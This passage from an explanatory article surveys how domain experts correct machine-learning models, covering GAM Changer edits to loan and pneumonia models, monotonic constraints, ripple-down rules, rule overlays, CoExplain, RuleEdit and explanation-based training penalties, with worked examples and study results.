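Wang and colleagues also tested GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The participants were seven data scientists who already built GAMs at work, four in finance, two in health care and one in media. Each spent about an hour with the program, working from a list of suggested edits. They rated its ease of use 6.14 out of 7 on average, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. Loan officers might find the program harder to use, since the participants had experience with GAMs and had volunteered through the website of a GAM software library.

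The participants disagreed about the curve for the debt-to-income ratio. The score for repaying rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level until about 8% and then fell until 40%. The early rise differs from what most people would expect, which is that more debt always means more risk. Five participants thought it made sense because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans.

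Two of these five, both in finance, raised the scores at the low end anyway, as the task list had suggested. One said that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would reflect inexperience. The other did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant from finance kept the rise and only smoothed out small bumps, attributing them to chance patterns in the data. One from health care was uncomfortable with raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first.

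The first of these reasons is about prediction and the second is about fairness, so evidence on defaults could refute only the first. It also matters who has the authority to edit the model, because all four participants in the study had a reasonable case, but their choices would have produced three different curves.

The fourth participant from finance considered it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. But this also involves judgment, because someone has to decide what to expect. This participant's practice was to train several models with different settings and choose an accurate one whose curves looked right. Chang, Tan and colleagues found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) that different training methods can produce contradictory curves that predict equally well. An expert may therefore object to a curve that another training method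 would not have produced. Comparing several models first would help to show whether this is the case.

### Fixing the direction before training

Several participants already corrected their models in other ways. One had a program that automatically smoothed the curves and forced them to rise or fall steadily. Two in finance had to remove counterintuitive patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and applicants will not understand why having less debt counted against them.

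A lender can prevent such a pattern by imposing a monotonic constraint before training. This is a rule that a feature's contribution may move in only one direction:

$$f_{\text{debt}}(a) \ge f_{\text{debt}}(b) \quad \text{whenever } a < b$$

Here f gives the score for repaying, so a higher debt ratio can never improve it. Training then searches only among models that obey the rule. The monotone tool makes the same correction after training. With one feature and squared error as the loss, the two methods produce the same curve. With more features they can differ, because the other curves adjust to the constraint during training, but a manual edit leaves them unchanged.

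That difference weakens the argument that the number of open accounts would capture inexperience. If a lender constrains the debt curve and retrains the model, the curve for open accounts can take over some of the lost information. When someone edits the finished model, the curve for open accounts does not change, so the model loses whatever the debt curve had contributed about inexperience.

The method also determines which applicants gain or lose points. Suppose applicants with a debt ratio below 3% have a score of 0.1 and an equally large group between 3% and 8% has 0.3. The two participants who changed the curve aligned the first group with the second, so both would get 0.3 and nobody's score would fall. Isotonic regression would give both groups 0.2, which also satisfies the rule but would lower the second group's score, though nobody had complained about that group.

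A constraint can also be too broad. One participant expected insurance claims to be high among children and old people and lower in between, so forcing the whole curve in one direction would be wrong. He liked being able to make one end fall and the other rise. A constraint also hides what the model would have learned without it. If the pneumonia researchers had required from the start that asthma never lower the risk, they would not have seen the pattern that led them to suspect the effects of treatment. Lenders would benefit from training one model without constraints and looking at its curves before they impose any. Wang and colleagues write that regulations may require monotonicity in financial models, but they do not name a specific regulation.

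### Effects that return through other features

The most serious technical problem arises when two features tend to occur together. Weld explains that a learning algorithm extracts as much signal as it can from the features it has, and so indirectly models the ones that are missing. The asthma score was a proxy for prompt care, which the records did not contain, and other features can also be proxies for it.

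Suppose a model also includes inhaler use as a feature. Most people with asthma use an inhaler, so training may split the apparent benefit of prompt care between the two features, giving scores of −0.3 to asthma and −0.2 to inhaler use. If a physician deletes only the asthma score, the model will still apply the −0.2 to every patient who uses an inhaler.

Dropping the asthma feature and retraining can be worse. In a linear model with these two features, the new inhaler score would be

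$$\tilde\beta_{\text{inhaler}} = \beta_{\text{inhaler}} + \delta\,\beta_{\text{asthma}}, \qquad \delta = P(\text{asthma} \mid \text{inhaler}) - P(\text{asthma} \mid \text{no inhaler})$$

and for log-odds the result is roughly the same when the effects are small. If 80% of inhaler users have asthma and 5% of other patients do, δ is 0.75 and the new score is −0.2 − 0.75 × 0.3 = −0.425.

| | Asthma score | Inhaler score | Total for a patient with both |
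|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Physician deletes the asthma score | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Data scientist drops asthma and retrains | none | −0.425 | −0.425 |

Retraining has restored most of the effect and spread the error to people who use an inhaler for reasons other than asthma, whose score has gone from −0.2 to −0.425. Dropping features is common. One of the data scientists in health care, after discussing the features with domain experts, removed those whose curves looked wrong. In this example it would be better to keep asthma in the model during training, so that its score includes its share of the effect, and delete that score afterwards. The hospital would have to repeat the deletion each time it retrained the model.

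GAM Changer's list of related features would help a physician discover that most patients with asthma use inhalers. It does not show whether the inhaler score contains part of the same error, so the physician has to judge the inhaler curve separately. The pneumonia data have this problem, since chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. A patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease could still get a misleadingly low score after the team's edit.

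Weld proposes adding the missing information instead. If the records showed whether a lung specialist had recently seen each patient, a retrained model would probably find that asthma itself raises the risk. He argues for this but does not test it. It would work only if the data included enough asthma patients who had not recently seen a specialist for the model to learn their outcomes.

### Prejudice and missing outcomes

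An expert can add an error to a GAM as easily as remove one. A credit analyst who distrusts people who change jobs often can lower their scores with a few clicks, and the change will affect every later applicant. One of the data scientists in finance warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their program is not guaranteed to prevent harmful bias or deliberate manipulation. An auditor who reads the stored comments could at least see what someone changed and why.

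Overall accuracy is of little use in judging the physicians' edits, because most edits affect too few patients to change it much and the test data share the training data's confounders. Wang and colleagues say an edited model should be judged by how it performs in its intended use. They did not measure whether the edits improved patients' outcomes, and the physicians who made or approved the edits belonged to the research team.

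In 2022 the researchers planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. No published report appears to show that the hospital used it. Georgia Tech's *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization*, a 2025 article about the lead author's thesis, describes GAM Changer but mentions no hospital that uses a model edited with it.

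*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an independent study of a commercial sepsis model used in two children's emergency departments, based on records from January 2021 to April 2024. When a child's score passed a threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to meet about the child. The researchers compared the model's performance with the vendor's figures. An edited model needs at least as much scrutiny, especially if its editors chose to accept more false alarms, because each false alarm would take nurses and doctors away from other children.

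Recent work on additive models has focused more on building them than on having experts edit them. Yagin, Aygun and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy is not enough*, applied one to sepsis risk in the emergency department. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes a more flexible model, in which a feature's contribution can vary with the patient's other features. (The "experts" in the title are parts of a neural network.) A penalty controls how much the contributions may vary, and so how close the model stays to a plain GAM. The extra flexibility could capture patterns that a single curve misses, but it would also make the model harder for a physician to edit, because there is no single score to delete if asthma's contribution differs from patient to patient.

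## How can an expert correct a model by writing rules?

A physician who redraws a curve changes it for every patient and has no simple way to add an exception. A rule can include one, as the loan officer's rule about trainee doctors did. Experts corrected medical programs through rules decades ago, when those programs consisted almost entirely of rules, and researchers have since tried to give experts similar control over neural networks. An expert can easily state in a rule what should change, but judging how widely the change should apply is much harder.

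### Tracing a wrong conclusion to a rule

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on serious bacterial infections. It was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge consisted of if-then rules written by people, such as a rule that round bacteria growing in chains are probably streptococci. MYCIN linked many such rules together, so the cause of a wrong conclusion could lie several steps back. Randall Davis, a member of the Stanford group, wrote a companion program called TEIRESIAS to help physicians find the cause. A physician who disagreed with MYCIN could ask which rules had led to its conclusion, trace back through them to find what was wrong or missing, and enter a correction. TEIRESIAS then ran the case again.

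Researchers also reused MYCIN's software for other tasks. Janice Aikins and her co-authors describe PUFF, which they built on a generalised version of MYCIN and which became a working tool in a lung-function laboratory.

But changing a rule to correct one case can make the system wrong about another. If a physician narrows the streptococcus rule to suit one patient, any conclusion that depends on the rule may change for later patients, and rerunning the first patient's case won't reveal it. The more rules a system has, the harder it is to foresee such effects. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, called acquiring and maintaining knowledge major problems even in interpreting laboratory results, where medical expert systems had been most successful.

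### Exceptions attached to the rule that failed

Their solution was to leave the faulty rule as it is and attach an exception to it. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes the basic structure, a tree in which every rule can have two branches, labelled "except" and "false". The program handles a case as follows:

1. It starts with a default rule that fits every case.
2. If the case fits a rule, the program provisionally keeps that rule's answer and follows the "except" branch to look for an exception. If the case does not fit, it follows the "false" branch to the next alternative.
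3. When there is no further branch to follow, the last rule that fitted gives the answer.
4. If the expert rejects the answer, he or she writes a new rule, and the program attaches it at the point where the search ended.

The program also stores the case that prompted each rule. When a rule fails on a new case, the expert writes an exception, which must apply to the new case but not to the case stored with that rule.

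Suppose a pathologist writes comments on thyroid tests. The body produces more of a hormone called TSH when the thyroid is underactive, and thyroxine is the usual treatment. After three corrections, the program has these rules:

| Rule | Position | Condition | Comment on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exception to the default | TSH is high | The thyroid is probably underactive |
| 2 | Exception to rule 1 | The patient takes thyroxine | The dose may be too low |
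| 3 | Exception to rule 1, tried if rule 2 does not fit | The patient is recovering from a severe illness | The rise may be temporary, so repeat the test |

The pathologist wrote rule 1 for Anna, a 67-year-old outpatient, and rule 3 for Carla, a 72-year-old recovering from pneumonia. Before rule 3 existed, Carla's result fitted rule 1 but not rule 2, so the program reported that her thyroid was probably underactive. The pathologist disagreed, and the program showed him Anna's case beside Carla's and prompted him to enter a difference. It would have rejected a rule based on "over 65" because Anna is also over 65, whereas recovery from a severe illness applies only to Carla.

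The check protects only stored cases. A bad reason such as "over 70" would have passed, and the program would then have applied the comment that the rise might be temporary to every patient over 70 who had a high TSH and was not taking thyroxine. The tree can also require the pathologist to write the same rule twice. A patient who takes thyroxine and is recovering from a severe illness fits rule 2, so the program looks for exceptions to rule 2 and never reaches rule 3. If the comment about illness should apply to this patient too, the pathologist has to add it again under rule 2. But the same structure prevents a new rule from changing the answer for patients who do not reach it.

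A staff pathologist did all the maintenance on PEIRS (the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System) as part of his routine work and needed no programming skills. In its first nine months of operation, the system grew to more than 950 rules for thyroid tests, blood gases and other groups of tests, or about 24 new rules a week. This is good evidence that an expert can correct a rule-based system without a data scientist, though the number of rules is not evidence that the system's comments helped the physicians who received them.

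Commercial systems later used the method on a much larger scale. Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) describes how 12 laboratories used 185 sets of rules to process 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The software released 85.4% of the reports without a pathologist's check. It held back results with patterns it did not recognise and those that a pathologist's rule had marked for checking. The figure comes from the vendor and measures how much checking the laboratories avoided, not how often the released comments were right.

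### A rule laid over a learned model

In a ripple-down system, experts have to supply all the knowledge, but a lender whose model has learned from thousands of past loans would rather keep most of what the model learned and change one condition. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and then lowers the age condition to 26. Its model, trained on decisions made under the old policy, may keep rejecting applicants between 26 and 30. The lender could relabel its old applications or wait for new ones, but either way it would have to retrain the model.

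Daly and colleagues instead put an overlay between the applicant and the model. Separate software first approximates the model with if-then rules that the policy expert can read. The expert changes "over 30" to "over 26", and the overlay stores the old rule, the new rule and a transformation, which is an instruction for altering certain applications before the model sees them. If *e* is the old condition, *e′* the new one and *t* the transformation, then for every application *x*

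$$e'(x) = 1 \iff e(t(x)) = 1$$

An application meets the new condition exactly when its altered version meets the old one. Here *t* replaces any age above 26 and up to 30 with 31, one year past the old limit. The overlay then runs the model again on the altered application to check whether it would have approved the same person at 31.

A simpler system could just approve everyone who meets the new rule. But the model also considers facts that the readable rule leaves out, and the applicant's age may not be why it said no. Three invented applicants, all with a master's degree and an income of 60,000, show the difference:

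| Applicant | Age the model sees | Model's answer | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28, little debt | 31 | Approve | Approved | Approved |
| Aged 28, heavy debt | 31 | Decline | Declined | Approved |
| Aged 25, little debt | 25 | Decline | Declined | Declined |

Under a soft constraint, the lender accepts the model's answer to the altered application, but under a hard constraint the lender follows the expert's rule instead. Daly and colleagues suggest hard constraints for matters such as regulatory compliance. For the lender's new age policy, a soft constraint seems better, because lowering the age limit was not meant to excuse heavy debts.

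The overlay also avoids applying the same change twice when the lender retrains the model on newer data. It alters an application only when the model's first answer conflicts with the new rule, so once the retrained model already approves the 28-year-old, the overlay leaves the application unchanged.

It has a weakness that the inhaler example also showed. The overlay changes only the applicant's age. If the model has learned to rely on the length of an applicant's credit history, which is usually shorter for younger people, it may still treat a 28-year-old whose age has been changed to 31 as too young. Under the soft constraint, the model would then refuse people the new policy was meant to help.

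Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets with simulated users. The simulated expert's corrections came from rules that software had learned from the complete dataset, apparently including the cases the researchers later used for testing. A loan officer would not have this advantage. In the first experiment, the corrections improved accuracy between retrainings, and soft constraints mostly did better than hard ones. The exception was a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, where fixed rules determine the right answer.

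In another experiment, the original model was trained on only 2% of the data. Soft constraints soon fell behind a method that requested labels for selected cases and retrained the model, since altering the input helps little when the model has learned almost nothing. Hard constraints quickly outperformed that method. Daly and colleagues suggest that a lender could use a growing gap between the hard and soft versions as a sign that its model needs retraining.

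They also assumed that no two corrections conflict, but a bank with several policy experts could not assume this. More generally, Teso and colleagues observe that research on model editing typically assumes that experts give high-quality feedback.

Experts' corrections can also be added to a model by retraining it. FROTE, a method that Teso and colleagues list, changes the training data to agree with an edited rule. In *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024), health experts could change the data without writing rules. They could remove features from a diabetes model, set upper and lower limits on features to exclude implausible records, or choose from a list of problems in the data for the software to correct. The system then retrained the model and showed the change in accuracy. Across three studies with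 174 participants, those with more experience in their field were more confident and effective when they made changes by hand. However, an expert who knew of a missing condition had no way to state it.

### Turning a tree into a network and back

An overlay does not change the model. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) developed CoExplain, which turns a person's rules into a neural network and then trains that network further.

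The user first reads a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. CoExplain produces it by distillation, which means training a simple model (the tree) to imitate a complicated one (the network). The tree learns from the network's predictions instead of the true labels, so it should also reproduce the network's mistakes. In the researchers' user study, the trees were at most four questions deep and agreed with the networks on about 97% of cases.

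If the user edits the tree, CoExplain converts the new version into a network, a step the researchers call parsing. Take a tree that approves anyone who earns at least $50,000, approves people who earn less if they have been in their jobs for at least two years, and declines the rest. Each question becomes two neurons, the small calculating units of a network, one for yes and one for no. A neuron outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. Later neurons combine these outputs:

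$$p \text{ and } q = \max(0,\; p + q - 1) \qquad\qquad p \text{ or } q = \min(1,\; p + q)$$

For an applicant who earns $40,000 and has three years in the job, "earns less than $50,000" and "at least two years" both have the value 1, so the path that joins them gives max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The path for high earners gives 0. The output for approval is therefore min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, which matches the tree's answer.

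Training works by small adjustments, so it needs outputs that change gradually. CoExplain therefore replaces each sudden step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, which blurs the line between yes and no near the thresholds. For example, an applicant who earns exactly $50,000 gets 0.5 from both income neurons, although in the tree the answer would be a plain yes.

The user can then ask for one of two kinds of improvement. In the cautious kind, training may move the thresholds, perhaps from $50,000 to $52,000, but may not change the questions or their order. The user can also lock any threshold. In the bolder kind, training may adjust every weight, including those of spare neurons that started at zero, so the new tree may contain questions the user never wrote. The loss that training tries to reduce has three parts:

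$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda_b\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}}(\tilde{y}, \tilde{y}') + \lambda_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{topology}}(\hat{d}, d)$$

The first part measures how far the network's predictions ŷ are from the true labels y. The second compares the predictions of the new distilled tree, ỹ, with those of the user's tree, ỹ′. The third compares the structure of the two trees, using d, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other, and d̂, the network's estimate of d. CoExplain needs this estimate because it cannot train directly on a count of edits. The stated purpose of the third part is to keep the new tree close to the user's, but as printed it rewards an accurate estimate of the distance rather than a small distance.

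The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders. Suppose a new version of the model would reduce the data loss from 0.50 to 0.40 but raise the behaviour loss from 0.05 to 0.30. With λ_b at 0.2, the total loss without its third part would fall from 0.51 to 0.46, so training would move towards the new version. With λ_b at 1, it would rise from 0.55 to 0.70, so training would keep the old version, which follows the user's rules more closely.

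How to set the sliders depends on why the user disagrees with the model. A student who has guessed a cholesterol threshold should probably let the data correct it. But if a physician writes that asthma raises the risk from pneumonia, the hospital's records will appear to contradict her, and CoExplain may suggest restoring the error she has just corrected. Locking the rule would be safer than relying on her to recognise that error.

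### Students who preferred their own rules

Chen and colleagues first had 14 university students use a simple editing tool to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the students received a guideline rule and could see the accuracy of any rule they wrote. The guideline rules were more accurate, but most students preferred rules that followed their own logic. One said that focusing on accuracy made her choices less logical. The students also had trouble with numbers. Several wanted advice on where to set a threshold, such as a normal resting blood pressure, and some gave up on small adjustments after a few rounds and started again.

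It makes sense for a physician who knows why the records are misleading to prefer their own logic to a more accurate rule. But the students had little reason to trust their own knowledge of heart disease over the data, since only one of the 14 studied medicine.

The main experiment gave participants knowledge that the model lacked. The researchers divided each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the AI on one part, and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other. They assigned 43 people, mostly students in their early twenties from 18 fields of study, to three groups. The first could only read the AI's rules, the second could edit rules by hand, and the third could also ask CoExplain for improvements.

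| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Accuracy on data like the AI's original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data that fit the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing operations | None | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Editing time | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

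Editing moved the model towards what participants had been told and away from what it had learned. Whether this improves the model depends on which part of the data future cases resemble. With CoExplain, accuracy was higher on both parts than with editing by hand, and editing took less than half the time. However, guideline accuracy did not differ significantly across the three conditions overall, and the effect varied between tasks. Participants also started from the guideline rule, so anyone who changed little would have stayed close to it.

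People who could edit also predicted the AI's answers better. When they could see the explanation, they were right in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 62% to 77% for those who could only read. Several said they knew the rules because they had written them. Being able to predict what a rule will do is useful, but it is easier than judging whether the rule is right.

Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. Many of the suggestions were probably good, since they raised accuracy, but the high rate could also reflect automation bias. One participant noticed that the AI kept rejecting a house's age as a factor and decided that perhaps he should follow the AI.

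Chen and colleagues also estimated how many labels it would take to match these edits. On the heart disease task, a network needed labels for 148 of 460 cases to agree with the guideline as well as CoExplain did. At 6.6 seconds a label, that would take about 16 minutes. A cardiologist would need far more than 6.6 seconds to judge a real patient, so rules might save experts more time than this comparison suggests. But the researchers focused on lay users, and they say future work should study how domain experts would use the system and what kind of rules they would want.

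### Therapists and warning cues

The 21 participants in *RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026) included nine domain experts, all therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation. The other 12 were novices, a group of students and health workers with less experience of it. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink. They judged each patient's range of motion and compensation, such as lifting the shoulder or leaning the trunk to make up for a weak arm.

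A neural network made the same judgments. RuleEdit ran three simple rules alongside it, each of which compared one measurement with two thresholds to choose among three grades. When a rule disagreed with the network, RuleEdit showed the participant a warning. These disagreements identified the network's errors better than measures of its uncertainty did. On a scale of how well a signal finds errors without raising too many false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the rules scored 0.64 and the uncertainty measures scored 0.46 to 0.49.

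Each participant judged 14 cases with the warnings and 14 without. In each set, the AI was right in ten cases and wrong in four.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy after seeing it | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong AI answers that participants rejected | 41.6% | 62.1% |
| Correct AI answers that participants accepted | 88.1% | 95.2% |
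| Therapists' accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 70.2% | 83.4% |

This is a large improvement, and the therapists benefited about as much as the novices. The clearest change among the therapists was that they accepted 98.9% of the correct answers instead of 86.4%. They also rejected more of the wrong answers, but that increase was not statistically significant. Seeing no warning may have helped them as much as seeing one.

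The rules may also have helped because they were good predictors. Lee and Teo report that the chosen rules scored 0.91 on their own, while the network scored 0.83 for range of motion and 0.81 for compensation. If these figures are comparable, the rules gave participants a more accurate second opinion than the network did. But the researchers had selected the rules for their performance on held-out data, so the 0.91 is probably too high. Even with the warnings, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

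In the second part of the experiment, participants tried to improve the system. They could correct a grade, or choose a rule and move its thresholds. RuleEdit averaged the probabilities from the network and the three rules, equally weighted, so editing a rule could change the average but not the network. If the network gives a 70% probability of a normal movement and the rules give 20%, 30% and 40%, the average is 40%. Moving a threshold so that the first rule gives 60% raises the average to 50%.

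Before committing to a change, participants saw a preview. The simpler version showed the expected change in performance. The richer one also showed a map of similar patients and how their positions would shift. Lee and Teo then measured the effects of the edits offline, on held-out data:

| Change in performance, in percentage points | Simpler preview | Richer preview |
|---|---|---|
| Edits applied to the patient concerned, all participants | +11.5 | +36.4 |
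| The same, therapists only | +11.2 | +33.9 |
| Edits pooled or transferred across patients, all participants | +2.4 | −5.1 |
| The same, therapists only | +5.6 | −3.0 |

The richer preview made corrections better for the patient being reviewed but worse for other patients, and this was true of therapists' edits as well as novices'. Some of the gain for the one patient may come from the choice of cases, since participants worked on those where they disagreed with the AI or the AI was wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement.

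The global figures cover two different operations. Lee and Teo retrained the network on corrected grades pooled from all patients, but they applied one patient's edited rules to the others. The results therefore don't show how much of the loss came from the participants' rules and how much from the retraining. In a separate analysis of retraining on pooled grades, judgments of range of motion improved by about 2 points at best, but judgments of compensation got worse by about 15. Lee and Teo point out that compensation has to be assessed patient by patient.

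### Why a good local correction can be a bad global one

In an invented example, a stroke patient has an old injury that makes him lift his shoulder slightly in every movement. The model counts any lift of more than 3 centimetres as compensation for the stroke. His therapist knows about the injury and raises the threshold to 6 centimetres. The model had misjudged 8 of his 20 videos, and it now gets all 8 right.

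The other patients have 280 videos between them, 40 of which show a lift of between 3 and 6 centimetres. In 30 of the 40, the patient really is compensating. If the hospital applies the new threshold to everyone, the model corrects ten errors in this group and makes 30 new ones. For a judgment with two possible answers, the effect on accuracy is

$$\Delta = c\,(2q - 1)$$

where *c* is the share of cases whose answer changes and *q* is the share of those answers that were wrong before.

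| | Answers that change (*c*) | Of these, wrong before (*q*) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist's patient | 8 of 20 | 8 of 8 | +40 points |
| Other patients | 40 of 280 | 10 of 40 | −7 points |
| All patients | 48 of 300 | 18 of 48 | −4 points |

The edit helps when more than half of the answers it changes were wrong. The therapist could see that this was true for her patient, but his videos gave her no information about *q* for other patients.

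Her reasoning was not at fault either. She knew that this man lifts his shoulder because of an injury, but the rule recorded only that a lift of 5 centimetres is normal. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) note that the reasons people give for a decision are often incomplete and hold only for "examples like this one". An employer may say that they hired one candidate for a doctorate and many publications, and another for industry experience and large grants. Both explanations can be true, but a program that turned the first into a general rule would have rejected the second candidate.

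A preview can make the problem worse if it encourages the expert to keep adjusting a threshold until one patient's results look right. This may have happened with RuleEdit's richer preview, though Lee and Teo did not test this explanation. Pooling experts' edits is also difficult because two therapists may move the same threshold in opposite directions for good reasons. Majority voting, which Lee and Teo used when participants graded the same case differently, would settle the disagreement without showing how the patients differed.

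A better approach is to ask the expert for the missing condition. With ripple-down rules, the pathologist sees an earlier case and explains how the new one differs. Dix and colleagues propose a similar exchange for learned models. When the expert gives a surprising label, the system shows a very similar case with a different label, and the expert explains the difference. If shown another patient whose shoulder rises by 5 centimetres, the therapist would probably mention the injury. The hospital could then write the rule as "allow 6 centimetres if the patient has an old shoulder injury". The 30 patients' videos that the broader rule misjudged would keep their correct grades unless those patients also had old shoulder injuries.

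That rule works only if the hospital records old injuries. If it doesn't, the correction should apply only to that patient. Lee and Teo made this the default for edited rules. They recommend further safeguards before applying edits more widely, such as separate updates for each kind of judgment and a way to handle conflicting feedback. A hospital could also record the reasons for local corrections and look for repeats. If several therapists make the same exception for patients with old shoulder injuries, the hospital has good reason to start recording the injury, write one general rule, and test it on other patients before release.

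## Can a neural network be corrected through its explanations?

In RuleEdit, therapists edited rules about named measurements, such as how far a shoulder lifts. A neural network that reads X-rays receives only the brightness of each pixel, and no radiologist could write a useful rule about a single pixel. But a radiologist can mark part of an image as irrelevant to the diagnosis, and researchers have developed training methods that use such marks to change what a network relies on. They have also built networks that first predict findings a radiologist can name, such as a bone spur, and then predict the diagnosis from those findings, so that she can correct a finding directly. Both approaches have worked in experiments, though most of those experiments used software or stored labels in place of an expert.

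### A penalty for using the wrong part of an image

Training normally rewards a network only for right answers. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for reaching those answers through inputs that an expert has ruled out. The expert's marks form a table A, in which the entry A_nd is 1 if input d should not matter in case n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

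$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_{i}\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

In the "right answers" part, y_nk is 1 if case n belongs to class k (for example "malignant") and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to that class. This part grows when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The "right reasons" part contains the input gradient, which measures how much the logarithms of the predicted probabilities would change if input d changed slightly. Multiplying by A removes every input the expert did not mark, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. The last part is a common penalty on large weights θ, which discourages the network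 from fitting chance patterns. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a mole is malignant, and many of the harmless moles in its training photographs have a coloured patch beside them. For one such mole, it predicts a 10% chance of cancer, and the patch has a weight of −2 in the log-odds. With two classes, the gradient in the formula is the weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted chance of cancer. The gradient here is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. If the network ignored the patch, its prediction for this mole would rise to 45%.

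| | Prediction error | Penalty before weighting | Total with λ₁ = 0.1 | Total with λ₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses the patch | 0.11 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Network ignores the patch | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Raising λ₁ from 0.1 to 0.3 would make training favor the version that ignores the patch over the one that uses it. That version has a larger prediction error, which training can now reduce only by getting the network to use other evidence, such as the mole's border.

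Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" parts are about the same size. The usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out cases would be a mistake here, because the held-out photographs contain the same patches, so a penalty close to zero would do best.

Researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on digits without squares.

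The method may work with marks on only some of the images. In a simpler test with coloured pixels, marking about 1,000 images (5% of the data) switched the network from one valid rule to another. Marking 50 was enough when every training batch included some of the marked images.

### Asking the expert about one case at a time

An expert who marks images before training begins will spend time on many that make no difference. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, let the software choose what to ask. Their method, CAIPI, works in a loop:

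1. The software picks an unlabelled case from which the model should learn a lot, often one where the model is uncertain.
2. It shows the expert the model's prediction, with an explanation from LIME of which words or image regions contributed to it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the right answer. If the prediction is right but rests on irrelevant parts, the expert marks those parts.
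4. The software turns the marks into new training cases, retrains the model and picks another case, until the model is good enough or the expert has answered the agreed number of questions.

The software makes a new training case by copying the original with its label and replacing the marked part with random values or with the same part of another case. If a fraud analyst marks two irrelevant words in a payment description, and the software makes three copies for each word, the dataset gains six payments. The label stays the same in these payments even though the marked word changes, which weakens the link between that word and fraud. The method changes only the data, so it works for any kind of model, including those without gradients.

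*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) compared the altered copies with the gradient penalty on small pictures of clothing, again with misleading squares in the corners. Without corrections, a network was 48% accurate on images whose squares were random. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. The researchers simulated an annotator who marked every irrelevant part correctly, so a human expert's corrections would probably raise accuracy less.

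CAIPI users also review the explanations for right answers, which reveals bad reasoning that a hospital would miss if it looked only at rejected answers. People react to bad explanations when the task is simple enough. Schramowski and colleagues had 106 people watch a simulated AI learn to classify tiny black-and-white images by a rule the participants already knew. Participants lost trust in the AI if its explanations ended up showing a wrong rule, even though its predictions had become perfect.

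When a prediction is wrong, an expert using CAIPI corrects only the label, not the explanation. Early in training, the explanations can be so poor that they distract the expert, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

### Diseased leaves on a nutrient gel

Schramowski and colleagues also worked with plant biologists to correct a network that had learned a shortcut from real laboratory images. The network had to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from those infected with a fungus. The biologists had placed small leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel, and taken both ordinary colour and hyperspectral images of them. Hyperspectral images record many more wavelengths.

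The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which looked suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the gel around the leaf, even when the leaf had clear spots. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves, so the signal was real but would be useless in a field.

A biologist decided that the background was never a good reason for a diagnosis. The researchers could then mask the background in every image without asking her about each one. They retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty, which they applied to its last image-processing layer instead of to single pixels. To check the result, they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour:

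| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 95% |
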